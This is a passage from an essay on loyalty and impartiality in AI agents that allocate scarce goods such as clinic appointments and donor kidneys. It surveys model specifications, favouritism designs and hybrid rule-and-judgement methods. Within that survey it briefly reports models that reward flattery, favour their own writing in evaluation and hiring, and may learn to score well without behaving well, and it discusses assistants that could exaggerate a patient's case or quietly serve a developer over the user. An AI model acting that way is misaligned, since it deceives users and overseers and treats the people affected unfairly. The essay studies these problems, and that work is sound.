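OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, the source of the 57 rules in Liao and colleagues' test. Riedl and Desai report that, under the February 2025 edition, a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally OpenAI's default guidelines. OpenAI's limits on serious harm are at the top of this order, so developers and users cannot remove them. In editions from late 2025, OpenAI forbade its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself.

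Riedl and Desai object that this order of command, which settles whose instructions an agent follows when they conflict, allows disloyalty. OpenAI approves of a seller's assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own. This is reasonable for a shop assistant, because nobody mistakes one for a neutral adviser. But loyalty depends on whom an agent claims to serve, so the same behaviour would be wrong for an agent that claims to shop on the user's behalf. A developer's instructions could still produce it without the user's knowledge.

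### The last appointment at the clinic

Suppose on a Friday afternoon a clinic has one appointment left before Monday. Nadia has a painful ear infection and an AI assistant that books appointments for her. Owen, who is 71, has a swollen calf that might be a blood clot, which could kill him if it reached his lungs. He has no assistant and plans to phone when he has a moment. The clinic's own agent will assign the appointment.

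Nadia's assistant should try to get her the appointment. It can watch for cancellations, describe her symptoms fully and mention that she lives five minutes away. Even if it had to give other people's interests a quarter of the weight of hers, it would have no reason to hold back, because it doesn't know that Owen exists and so can't compare the two patients.

But the assistant can avoid making that comparison harder for the clinic. It should not exaggerate Nadia's pain, or book appointments at three clinics and later cancel two. It should also disclose that it is software acting for a particular patient. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell them, which raises prices and leaves restaurants with empty tables. A restaurant might want to block these bots but still welcome agents acting for real customers, which it can do only if agents disclose whom they represent.

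The clinic's agent, by contrast, takes instructions from the clinic but allocates among patients who all rely on the clinic, so the fiduciary duty of impartiality is a good model. The agent may put Owen first because his condition is more dangerous, but it must not put Nadia first because her insurer pays more or because the company that made the agent also made her assistant.

A general-purpose language model could favour Nadia over Owen without any bad motive. It is trained to help whoever is asking, and when Nadia's assistant contacts the clinic, Owen has not phoned yet, so he is not part of the conversation. The clinic would need to instruct its agent to act for all the patients, and perhaps to collect requests for an hour before deciding.

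If the clinic instead gives the appointment to the first person who asks, Owen has almost no chance of getting it. An assistant that checks every minute will notice a cancellation within a minute. If Owen phones every two hours, the chance that his next call comes within that minute is 1 in 120. Once some patients have assistants, "first come, first served" favours them, even though the rule hasn't changed.

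One defence of Nadia's assistant is that favouring one's principal is fair if everyone has an agent. Each patient then has an agent to press her case, as each side in court has a lawyer, and nobody loses out because of other people's loyalties. This would answer the complaint of the friendless person in Lange's three-person society, who always missed out when the other two helped each other.

Even if every patient has an equally capable assistant, however, the assistants can make the allocation worse by favouring their own users. If they all check for appointments every second, the slot goes to whichever happens to check first, so a patient with an earache is as likely to get it as one with a possible blood clot. If the clinic instead asks for urgency on a scale of 1 to 10 and every assistant adds two points, up to the maximum, patients who should score 8, 9 and 10 all score 10, and the clinic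 can no longer tell which of them is in most danger.

The clinic can reduce this problem by asking for facts it can check, such as a temperature or a photograph of the leg. Benthall and Shekman give similar advice about combining several people's interests. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that any method of choosing one winner from people's rankings of three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards insincere votes. They therefore recommend assessing people's interests in a separate step from combining them.

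The more serious objection is that people will not have equal access to agents. Aguirre and colleagues worry that loyal assistants might be most easily available to people who can pay for them. Suppose 100 patients want one appointment, and the 40 with assistants are each twice as likely to get it as the 60 without. Each patient with an assistant has a 1.43 per cent chance and each patient without one has a 0.71 per cent chance, compared with 1 per cent if nobody had one. The patients without assistants have lost more than a quarter of their chance, although their health has not changed.

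But patients were never equal. Some have a confident daughter who phones at eight o'clock sharp, and a cheap assistant might be most helpful to those who have nobody. Assistants could therefore narrow the gap or widen it, depending on who gets them. Without waiting to find out which, the clinic can ask everyone the same questions, by phone as well as online, and ignore how quickly or fluently they answer. Nadia's assistant can then favour her as far as honesty allows, because the clinic does not let that loyalty decide who is seen. This arrangement is first-order partiality under second-order impartiality, and it depends on the clinic keeping its own process impartial.

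According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, a policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026 will also require clinics that use Claude to have qualified humans oversee decisions affecting health and to tell the people affected that AI is being used.

### A companion with favourites

Some designers want artificial agents to have favourites. *Love for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) presents a design for a companion chatbot that treats familiar users better than strangers. Cochinescu suspects that a system cannot matter to people unless it can prefer some of them to others, but he presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it on people.

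The design divides the chatbot's resources into a floor and a surplus. Every user gets the floor, which includes a basic length of response and four items retrieved from memory. Users compete for a fixed surplus of longer answers, extra memory and messages that the chatbot starts itself. Each user's share is proportional to a weight

g = τ × (1 − e^(−d/12)),

where d is the number of turns the user has taken in conversation and τ is a "trust" score between 0 and 1.

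Suppose user A has taken 40 turns and has a trust score of 0.8, while user B has taken 4 turns and has a score of 0.1. Their weights are about 0.77 and 0.03. If a third user has a weight of 0.25, A gets six of the eight opportunities for the chatbot to start a conversation, the third user gets two, and B gets none but still receives the floor. Unlike human affection, the chatbot's favouring of A is capped by the size of the surplus.

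The trust score is a questionable basis for favouritism. It rises mainly with the length of a user's messages, up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so the chatbot would take longer to favour someone who finds typing difficult. Cochinescu acknowledges a related problem, that people often write shorter messages as they get to know each other.

He tested the design with scripted users and one very small language model. The chatbot treated familiar users differently, and the difference grew with the length of the relationship. But in the largest test, about nine-tenths of the difference remained when he replaced the user's history with somebody else's. He had therefore mostly measured a preference for users with a history, even if it was someone else's. Partialists who think a relationship with a particular person justifies favouring her would find little favouring of that kind here.

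The test of the floor was also weak, because the chatbot and the unmodified model received identical prompts for strangers and so treated them equally well. Cochinescu notes that he did not test whether the floor would hold when many users competed for the system at once. An early version gave familiar users less relevant answers because it brought up its history with them too often.

Cochinescu, who works on a commercial companion app, adds that in real use the company should disclose the favouritism, reduce it when a user shows signs of dependence, and never base it on payment or on keeping users engaged. These conditions address the conflicts of interest that worried Aguirre and colleagues. The floor, a basic share guaranteed to everybody, is a sensible protection for strangers when the good is conversation, which the chatbot can divide. It would not help Owen, because a clinic can't divide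 its last appointment.

### Partiality that nobody asked for

Models may also have preferences that no designer chose. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models rated their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also favoured it more.

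The preference extends beyond a model's own work. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, asked models to choose between products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose options described by a language model. To check whether those descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose. People preferred the machine-written descriptions less often than the models did, which suggests that quality was not the whole explanation.

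A model's preference for its own writing can affect who gets a job. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their CVs were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple measures that made it harder for the model to recognise its own writing reduced the bias by more than half.

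These models may simply rate familiar phrasing more highly, without any loyalty to other machines. Whatever the cause, by Gert's definition an employer's model is not impartial between applicants if its choice depends on which software they used. Such a preference also gives people a reason to buy whichever assistant the employer has, which worsens the inequality between agents.

The same thing could happen at the clinic. Nadia's assistant sends a clear paragraph in the style the clinic's agent would use, while Owen leaves a rambling message about his leg. The clinic could test for this as it would for bias about names, by changing only the style of old requests.

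## How can rules and judgement be combined in one agent?

A clinic that has tested its agent for favouritism must still decide how much judgement to allow it. A fixed rule would rank Nadia and Owen the same way every time, but it might not account for something unusual about Owen. A model that judges freely might account for it, but might also rank the two differently the next day. Researchers and developers have proposed several designs that combine rules and judgement.

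| Design | Who judges | When | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from a survey | Members of the public | Before the agent starts work | The weights |
| Limits around judgement | The model | In each case | A few prohibitions |
| Scored criteria | Developers, then the model | In training, then in each case | The criteria and weights used in training |
| Simulated agreement | The model | In unusual cases | The ordinary rules and the standard for a good agreement |
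| Override and appeal | An official, then a reviewer | When someone doubts the rule's answer | The rule and the procedure for departing from it |

### Turning public choices into weights

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor, such as a spouse, who is not compatible with them. A kidney exchange matches these pairs with one another so that each donor can give to another pair's patient. Often several sets of matches would allow the largest possible number of transplants, and the usual software picks one arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked out how to let the public break these ties.

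1. They asked 100 people online which features of patients a policy ought to consider and which it ought not to. The most popular were age (80 mentions for and 10 against), behaviour that affects health, such as drinking (53 and 5), and general health (44 and 9).
2. From these features they made eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either healthy otherwise or had skin cancer in remission.
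3. Another 289 people chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.
4. The researchers used these choices to give each kind of patient a score.
5. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that achieve it, the algorithm then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers patient i to patient j is

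P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The young light drinker without cancer scores 1, and the same patient with cancer scores 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first over the second 81 per cent of the time (1/1.236). The old heavy drinker with cancer scores 0.003.

These scores measure how often people prefer one patient, not how much more important they think it is to save her. But when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, their simulations gave nearly the same results. They used the scores only to break ties because nobody had asked the participants to compare, say, two patients of one kind with three of another.

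The scores had a large effect on which patients found a match, even though they only broke ties. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With them, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those where the patient has type O.

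Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which would need medical advice and the views of patients, donors and surgeons. The survey also doesn't show why people chose as they did. Someone who passed over the heavy drinker may have thought the drinker had a weaker claim, or just that a new kidney would do him less good. An exchange that accepted only the second reason could not work out from the survey how much of the weight to keep.

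### A second opinion for a tired surgeon

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose comparing his choice with a prediction of what he would say in better conditions.

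Researchers call the method a hybrid because people supply the morally relevant features, as in a set of principles, while machine learning is used to work out how the features combine. The researchers first ask the public and doctors which features should and should not count. They edit and retest the answers, then sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and disputed. In early surveys, most people thought urgency and time on the waiting list should count and race, religion and wealth should not, but they disagreed about criminal records and dependants.

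The surgeon then judges hundreds of cases in which the relevant features conflict, and he can choose to toss a coin. A program learns to predict his choices, and the researchers try to correct the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias. To correct for ignorance, for example, they would give people more information about the patients and see how their choices changed. The surgeon still makes the decision, but if the corrected prediction differs from what he thinks at three in the morning, he has a reason to stop and reflect or to call a colleague.

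This keeps a person responsible and uses his own values rather than a stranger's, but the corrections are difficult. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that someone who gives a feature great weight when he sees nine facts about each patient, but not when he sees three, may be confused. They admit that he may instead be responding sensibly to the context. For example, having several children might count in a patient's favour until we learn that he has a conviction for child abuse. Whoever corrects the model has to decide which changes in weight are mistakes, and so makes part of the moral judgement for the surgeon. The researchers had not tested all these corrections when they proposed them.

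### Which answer should the rule copy?

Both methods assume that people's answers reveal a settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people the same questions about allocating kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a case, participants in the second of the two studies departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time. In controversial cases, participants across both studies did so 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average.

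A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

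Some of these changes may be improvements. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, so a designer would not know whether to copy the early or the late answers. Interviews can help, but they may also change people's minds. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two interviewees who had to give their reasons changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependants matter.

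People may also have no preference to reveal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group could toss a coin instead of choosing, and did so in 275 of 930 answers. The other group had to choose, and 83 per cent of its choices went to the more popular patient. If undecided people chose at random when forced to, splitting the first group's coin tosses evenly between the patients would predict this figure, but it gives 77 per cent. Leaving the tosses out gives 89 per cent. A patient's popularity therefore depends partly on whether the survey lets people decline to choose.

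Instability is a bigger problem for the surgeon's assistant than for the kidney exchange. Suppose 63 per cent of the public favour one patient and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 15 per cent of the time. That patient still leads with 59 per cent of the votes, and Freedman and colleagues found that only the order of the scores mattered much. A model of one surgeon cannot average out these errors across many people. It is also likely to be least reliable in the difficult cases where he most wants a second opinion.

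Averaging people's views does not help if they all change together. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model of personal assistants to show how software that relies on an old picture of people's values can hold back their adaptation to new conditions. An exchange could repeat its survey every few years, but the weights might then change while patients are waiting.

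### Judgement inside a few limits

Developers of general-purpose language models cannot survey the public about every decision their models will face. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic relies mostly on the judgement of its model, Claude. One reason it gives, besides the general drawbacks of rules, is that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour much more widely. If Claude were trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was no use to the person, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

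The exceptions are a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these against other considerations, however persuasive the argument for crossing one. Anthropic accepts that a constraint may be wrong in a particular case, as Schauer thought we must if we are to have rules at all.

None of Claude's hard constraints is about sharing scarce goods, so a clinic that used Claude would have to add its own. It might forbid the agent to consider a patient's insurer, or to put a routine complaint ahead of a possible emergency. Within those limits the agent would use judgement, so two patients with earache might get different answers on different days.

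OpenAI's Model Spec contains more specific rules, which should make violations easier to identify, but only if models interpret the rules consistently. Liao and colleagues found that models often do not interpret them consistently.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) criticise Anthropic's approach on the grounds that a constitution can tell a model to be helpful and to avoid harm, but it is hard to specify in words how much of one to trade for the other. They also asked three models to rank answers using the constitution as a guide. One model, Google's Gemma 3, rewarded flattery of the user's opinions, although the constitution explicitly discourages it.

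### Turning principles into scores

Gaebler and colleagues try to solve this problem by making the weights explicit. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or gives needlessly harsh feedback. A language model scores each possible answer on the criteria, and the answer's reward is the weighted sum

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

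where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. The experiments used 89 criteria, because many of the others hardly ever applied. The initial weights came from the three models' rankings of answers. The researchers could then change a weight, pick the highest-scoring answer to each question, and train the model on those answers.

Suppose a clinic's model drafts two letters to a patient who did not get an appointment. The first scores 0.9 for explaining the reason and 0.4 for tact, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the criteria count equally, the second letter wins, 1.4 to 1.3. If explanation counts double, the first wins, 2.2 to 1.9. The clinic still has to choose the weights, but scoring the letters this way lets anyone see them.

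Changing the weights mostly had the intended effect. A larger penalty for flattery made all three models less likely to rate a text highly just because the user liked it, even for kinds of text that were not in the training data. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful, so developers still had to choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

In one experiment relevant to favouritism, researchers deliberately added gender stereotypes to training data about which job to recommend to a person. Models trained with ordinary reward models largely picked up the bias, while those trained with the scored criteria changed little. The criteria could detect that a model treated men and women differently, but could not directly reward it for favouring one sex in a particular job. Bias could still enter through other criteria that correlated with the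 stereotype.

Gaebler and colleagues did not test the method on allocating scarce goods. They warn that it does not directly control any behaviour missing from the list, and that stronger training might teach a model to score well without behaving well. The weights also shape the model only during training. When the model later turns down a patient, nobody can find out why by adding up 89 scores, as they could by adding up the scores on a housing questionnaire.

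### Asking what people would agree to

In Levine and colleagues' resource-rational contractualism, the agent usually follows ordinary rules, but when a case seems worth the effort, it estimates what the people affected would agree to. The designers must specify what makes an agreement good, but they do not have to foresee the exceptions.

That choice matters a great deal when only one person can have the good. Suppose the agent multiplies people's gains together, as in the example of the queue. Owen would gain 100 from the clinic's last appointment, Nadia would gain 5, and neither gets it if they do not agree. Giving it to Owen scores 100 × 0 = 0, and giving it to Nadia also scores 0. The agent can do better by offering them chances. If Owen's chance is q, the score is

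100q × 5(1 − q) = 500q(1 − q),

which is highest when q is one half. The sizes of the two gains make no difference to this result, so a possible blood clot gets the same chance as an earache.

The answer changes if the agent imagines patients agreeing on a policy behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone falls ill. Someone equally likely to be in Owen's position or Nadia's can expect to gain 50 if the clinic puts danger first, but only about 26 if it tosses a coin, so both would choose to put danger first. The agent therefore needs to be told whether the imagined bargain takes place before or after patients fall ill, and that instruction may settle the case before any simulation begins.

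The design seems promising for exceptions to a queue, where everyone might need an exception someday. No one appears to have tested it on real allocation. An agent using it would also have to predict what strangers would accept, and models do not always predict this well, even for hypothetical kidney allocations.

### Letting people overrule the rule

The oldest way to combine rules and judgement is to let an official depart from the rule. In the full version, the official records the reason, and anyone who loses out can ask someone else to review it. American officials already depart from the kidney waiting list, but without reliable safeguards like these.

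In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) designed a program that recommends when a kidney should leave the normal sequence. It estimates p, the chance that a hospital will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list carries a penalty of 1 because the kidney may be wasted. Skipping patients for a kidney that someone on the list would soon have taken carries a penalty of β because it is unfair to them.

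- The expected cost of keeping to the list is 1 − p.
- The expected cost of leaving it is βp.
- Leaving the list is therefore better when p is below 1/(1 + β).

The researchers set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds. For a kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance, the penalty is 0.4 for keeping to the list and 0.3 for leaving it, so the program would leave the list. If unfairness counted as much as waste, the penalty for leaving would be 0.6 and the program would keep to the list. Setting β is a moral judgement that somebody makes once for all patients.

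The program uses two models with readable rules, each of which gives a range for p. A model recommends an action only if its whole range is on one side of the threshold. If neither model recommends an action, or they recommend opposite ones, the program refers the kidney to someone else. Otherwise it acts on the recommendation. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it settled 93.5 per cent and referred 6.5 per cent. It would have flagged 70 per cent of the better-quality kidneys that were eventually thrown away, although hospitals might not have used them.

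Although these figures look good, about one in six of the kidneys that hospitals accepted early would have left the list unnecessarily. The program also seems to refer the wrong cases. When only one of the two models was confident, the program followed it and was right just 57 or 61 per cent of the time, depending on which model it followed. On the kidneys it referred, a more complex model was right 70 per cent of the time. That model stood in for the human experts, so the study does not show how well people would have decided.

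Pollack and colleagues also had a language model compare 113 of the program's rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, having doctors review the cases under 43 others, and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys surgeons have often refused although recent studies suggest that many work well. The comparison is useful for finding outdated habits, but it is not a strong reason to reverse the rules, because they predict whether hospitals will accept a kidney. A kidney that would work well may still go to waste if hospitals keep refusing it.

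The program could still help American officials keep the records they need. An official who skipped patients on the list could enter the predicted chance of acceptance, the number of refusals so far and her reason. A reviewer could then see whether she skipped patients mainly when kidneys were at real risk or mainly to send them to one convenient hospital.

Evidence on whether overriding helps is mixed. The hiring managers who most often overruled a test chose people who left their jobs sooner, while child welfare staff in Allegheny County were good at spotting faulty scores. Neither study tested whether recording a reason improves decisions or whether appeals correct them.

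An appeal also has to come in time. A housing agency can restore a family's place on a list if it was wrongly removed, but a kidney can't be reassigned once surgeons have transplanted it. For organs, it may be more useful to let patients challenge the rule and the facts recorded about them before an offer is made, and to review overrides afterwards too.

### What a refused patient could find out

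The five designs have different weaknesses. Nobody seems to have compared them all on the same cases, so the table is based mostly on how they work rather than on measurements.

| Design | Consistency | Unusual cases | Resistance to gaming | Can a refused person learn and contest the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from a survey | High | Misses anything not on the list of features | Good for age, poor for facts people can hide, such as past drinking | Can check the facts and the score, but the weights come from strangers |
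| Limits around judgement | High only at the limits | Can respond to them | Limits resist persuasion better than judgement does | Can get an explanation, but it may not be the real cause |
| Scored criteria | Not tested on allocation | Can respond, within what training taught | The model may learn to score well without behaving well | Can read the criteria, but not trace a refusal to them |
| Simulated agreement | High in ordinary cases | Good if the agent notices them | People may pretend that their case is special | Can dispute the agreement, which nobody actually made |
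| Override and appeal | Depends on how often officials depart from the rule | Good when officials know something the rule leaves out | Open to pressure from people who know the officials | Yes, if the agency gives notice, keeps records and has an independent reviewer |

For decisions about organs or homes, the last column should count heavily, because the person who loses out has a claim to the good, not just a wish for it. Override and appeal does best in that column, but only with safeguards that take time and money. An agency can also combine designs. For example, it could use a survey to set the weights in a published rule, and a language model to refer unusual cases to an official, without letting the model move anyone up or down the list.

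### Whom do people want to decide?

People may reject a well-designed agent simply because it is a machine. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, February 2024) reports several studies of how people compare human staff with computer programs that manage waiting lists. In one survey, 800 people rated how acceptable it was to let each decide, and the average was 3.95 for staff and 2.93 for programs.

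The participants rated programs as less biased and less prone to error, and staff as much more capable of feeling emotion, communicating and adapting to the patient. Those who thought a program could communicate and adapt found it more acceptable, but those who thought it unbiased did not find it significantly more acceptable.

Rolison and colleagues found that telling people how well each decision-maker performed could reverse their preference for humans if the program did well enough, especially at avoiding bias and errors. In one of their studies, participants saw star ratings that an independent panel had supposedly given each centre. Real patients rarely have such ratings. Longoni and colleagues had earlier found that people preferred a doctor even when told that a program performed as well or better, partly because they expected the program to overlook what was unusual about them.

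That worry is a reason to expect people to prefer a program that a person can overrule, but these studies mainly compared staff with programs rather than testing the combination. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study, cited by Pollack and colleagues, in which Yüksel Elgin and Elgin interviewed 23 healthcare workers about using AI to allocate resources. The workers wanted AI to support clinical expertise rather than replace it, with people reviewing its decisions. So few interviews cannot show how common this view is, and patients on a waiting list might care less than clinicians about keeping clinicians in charge.
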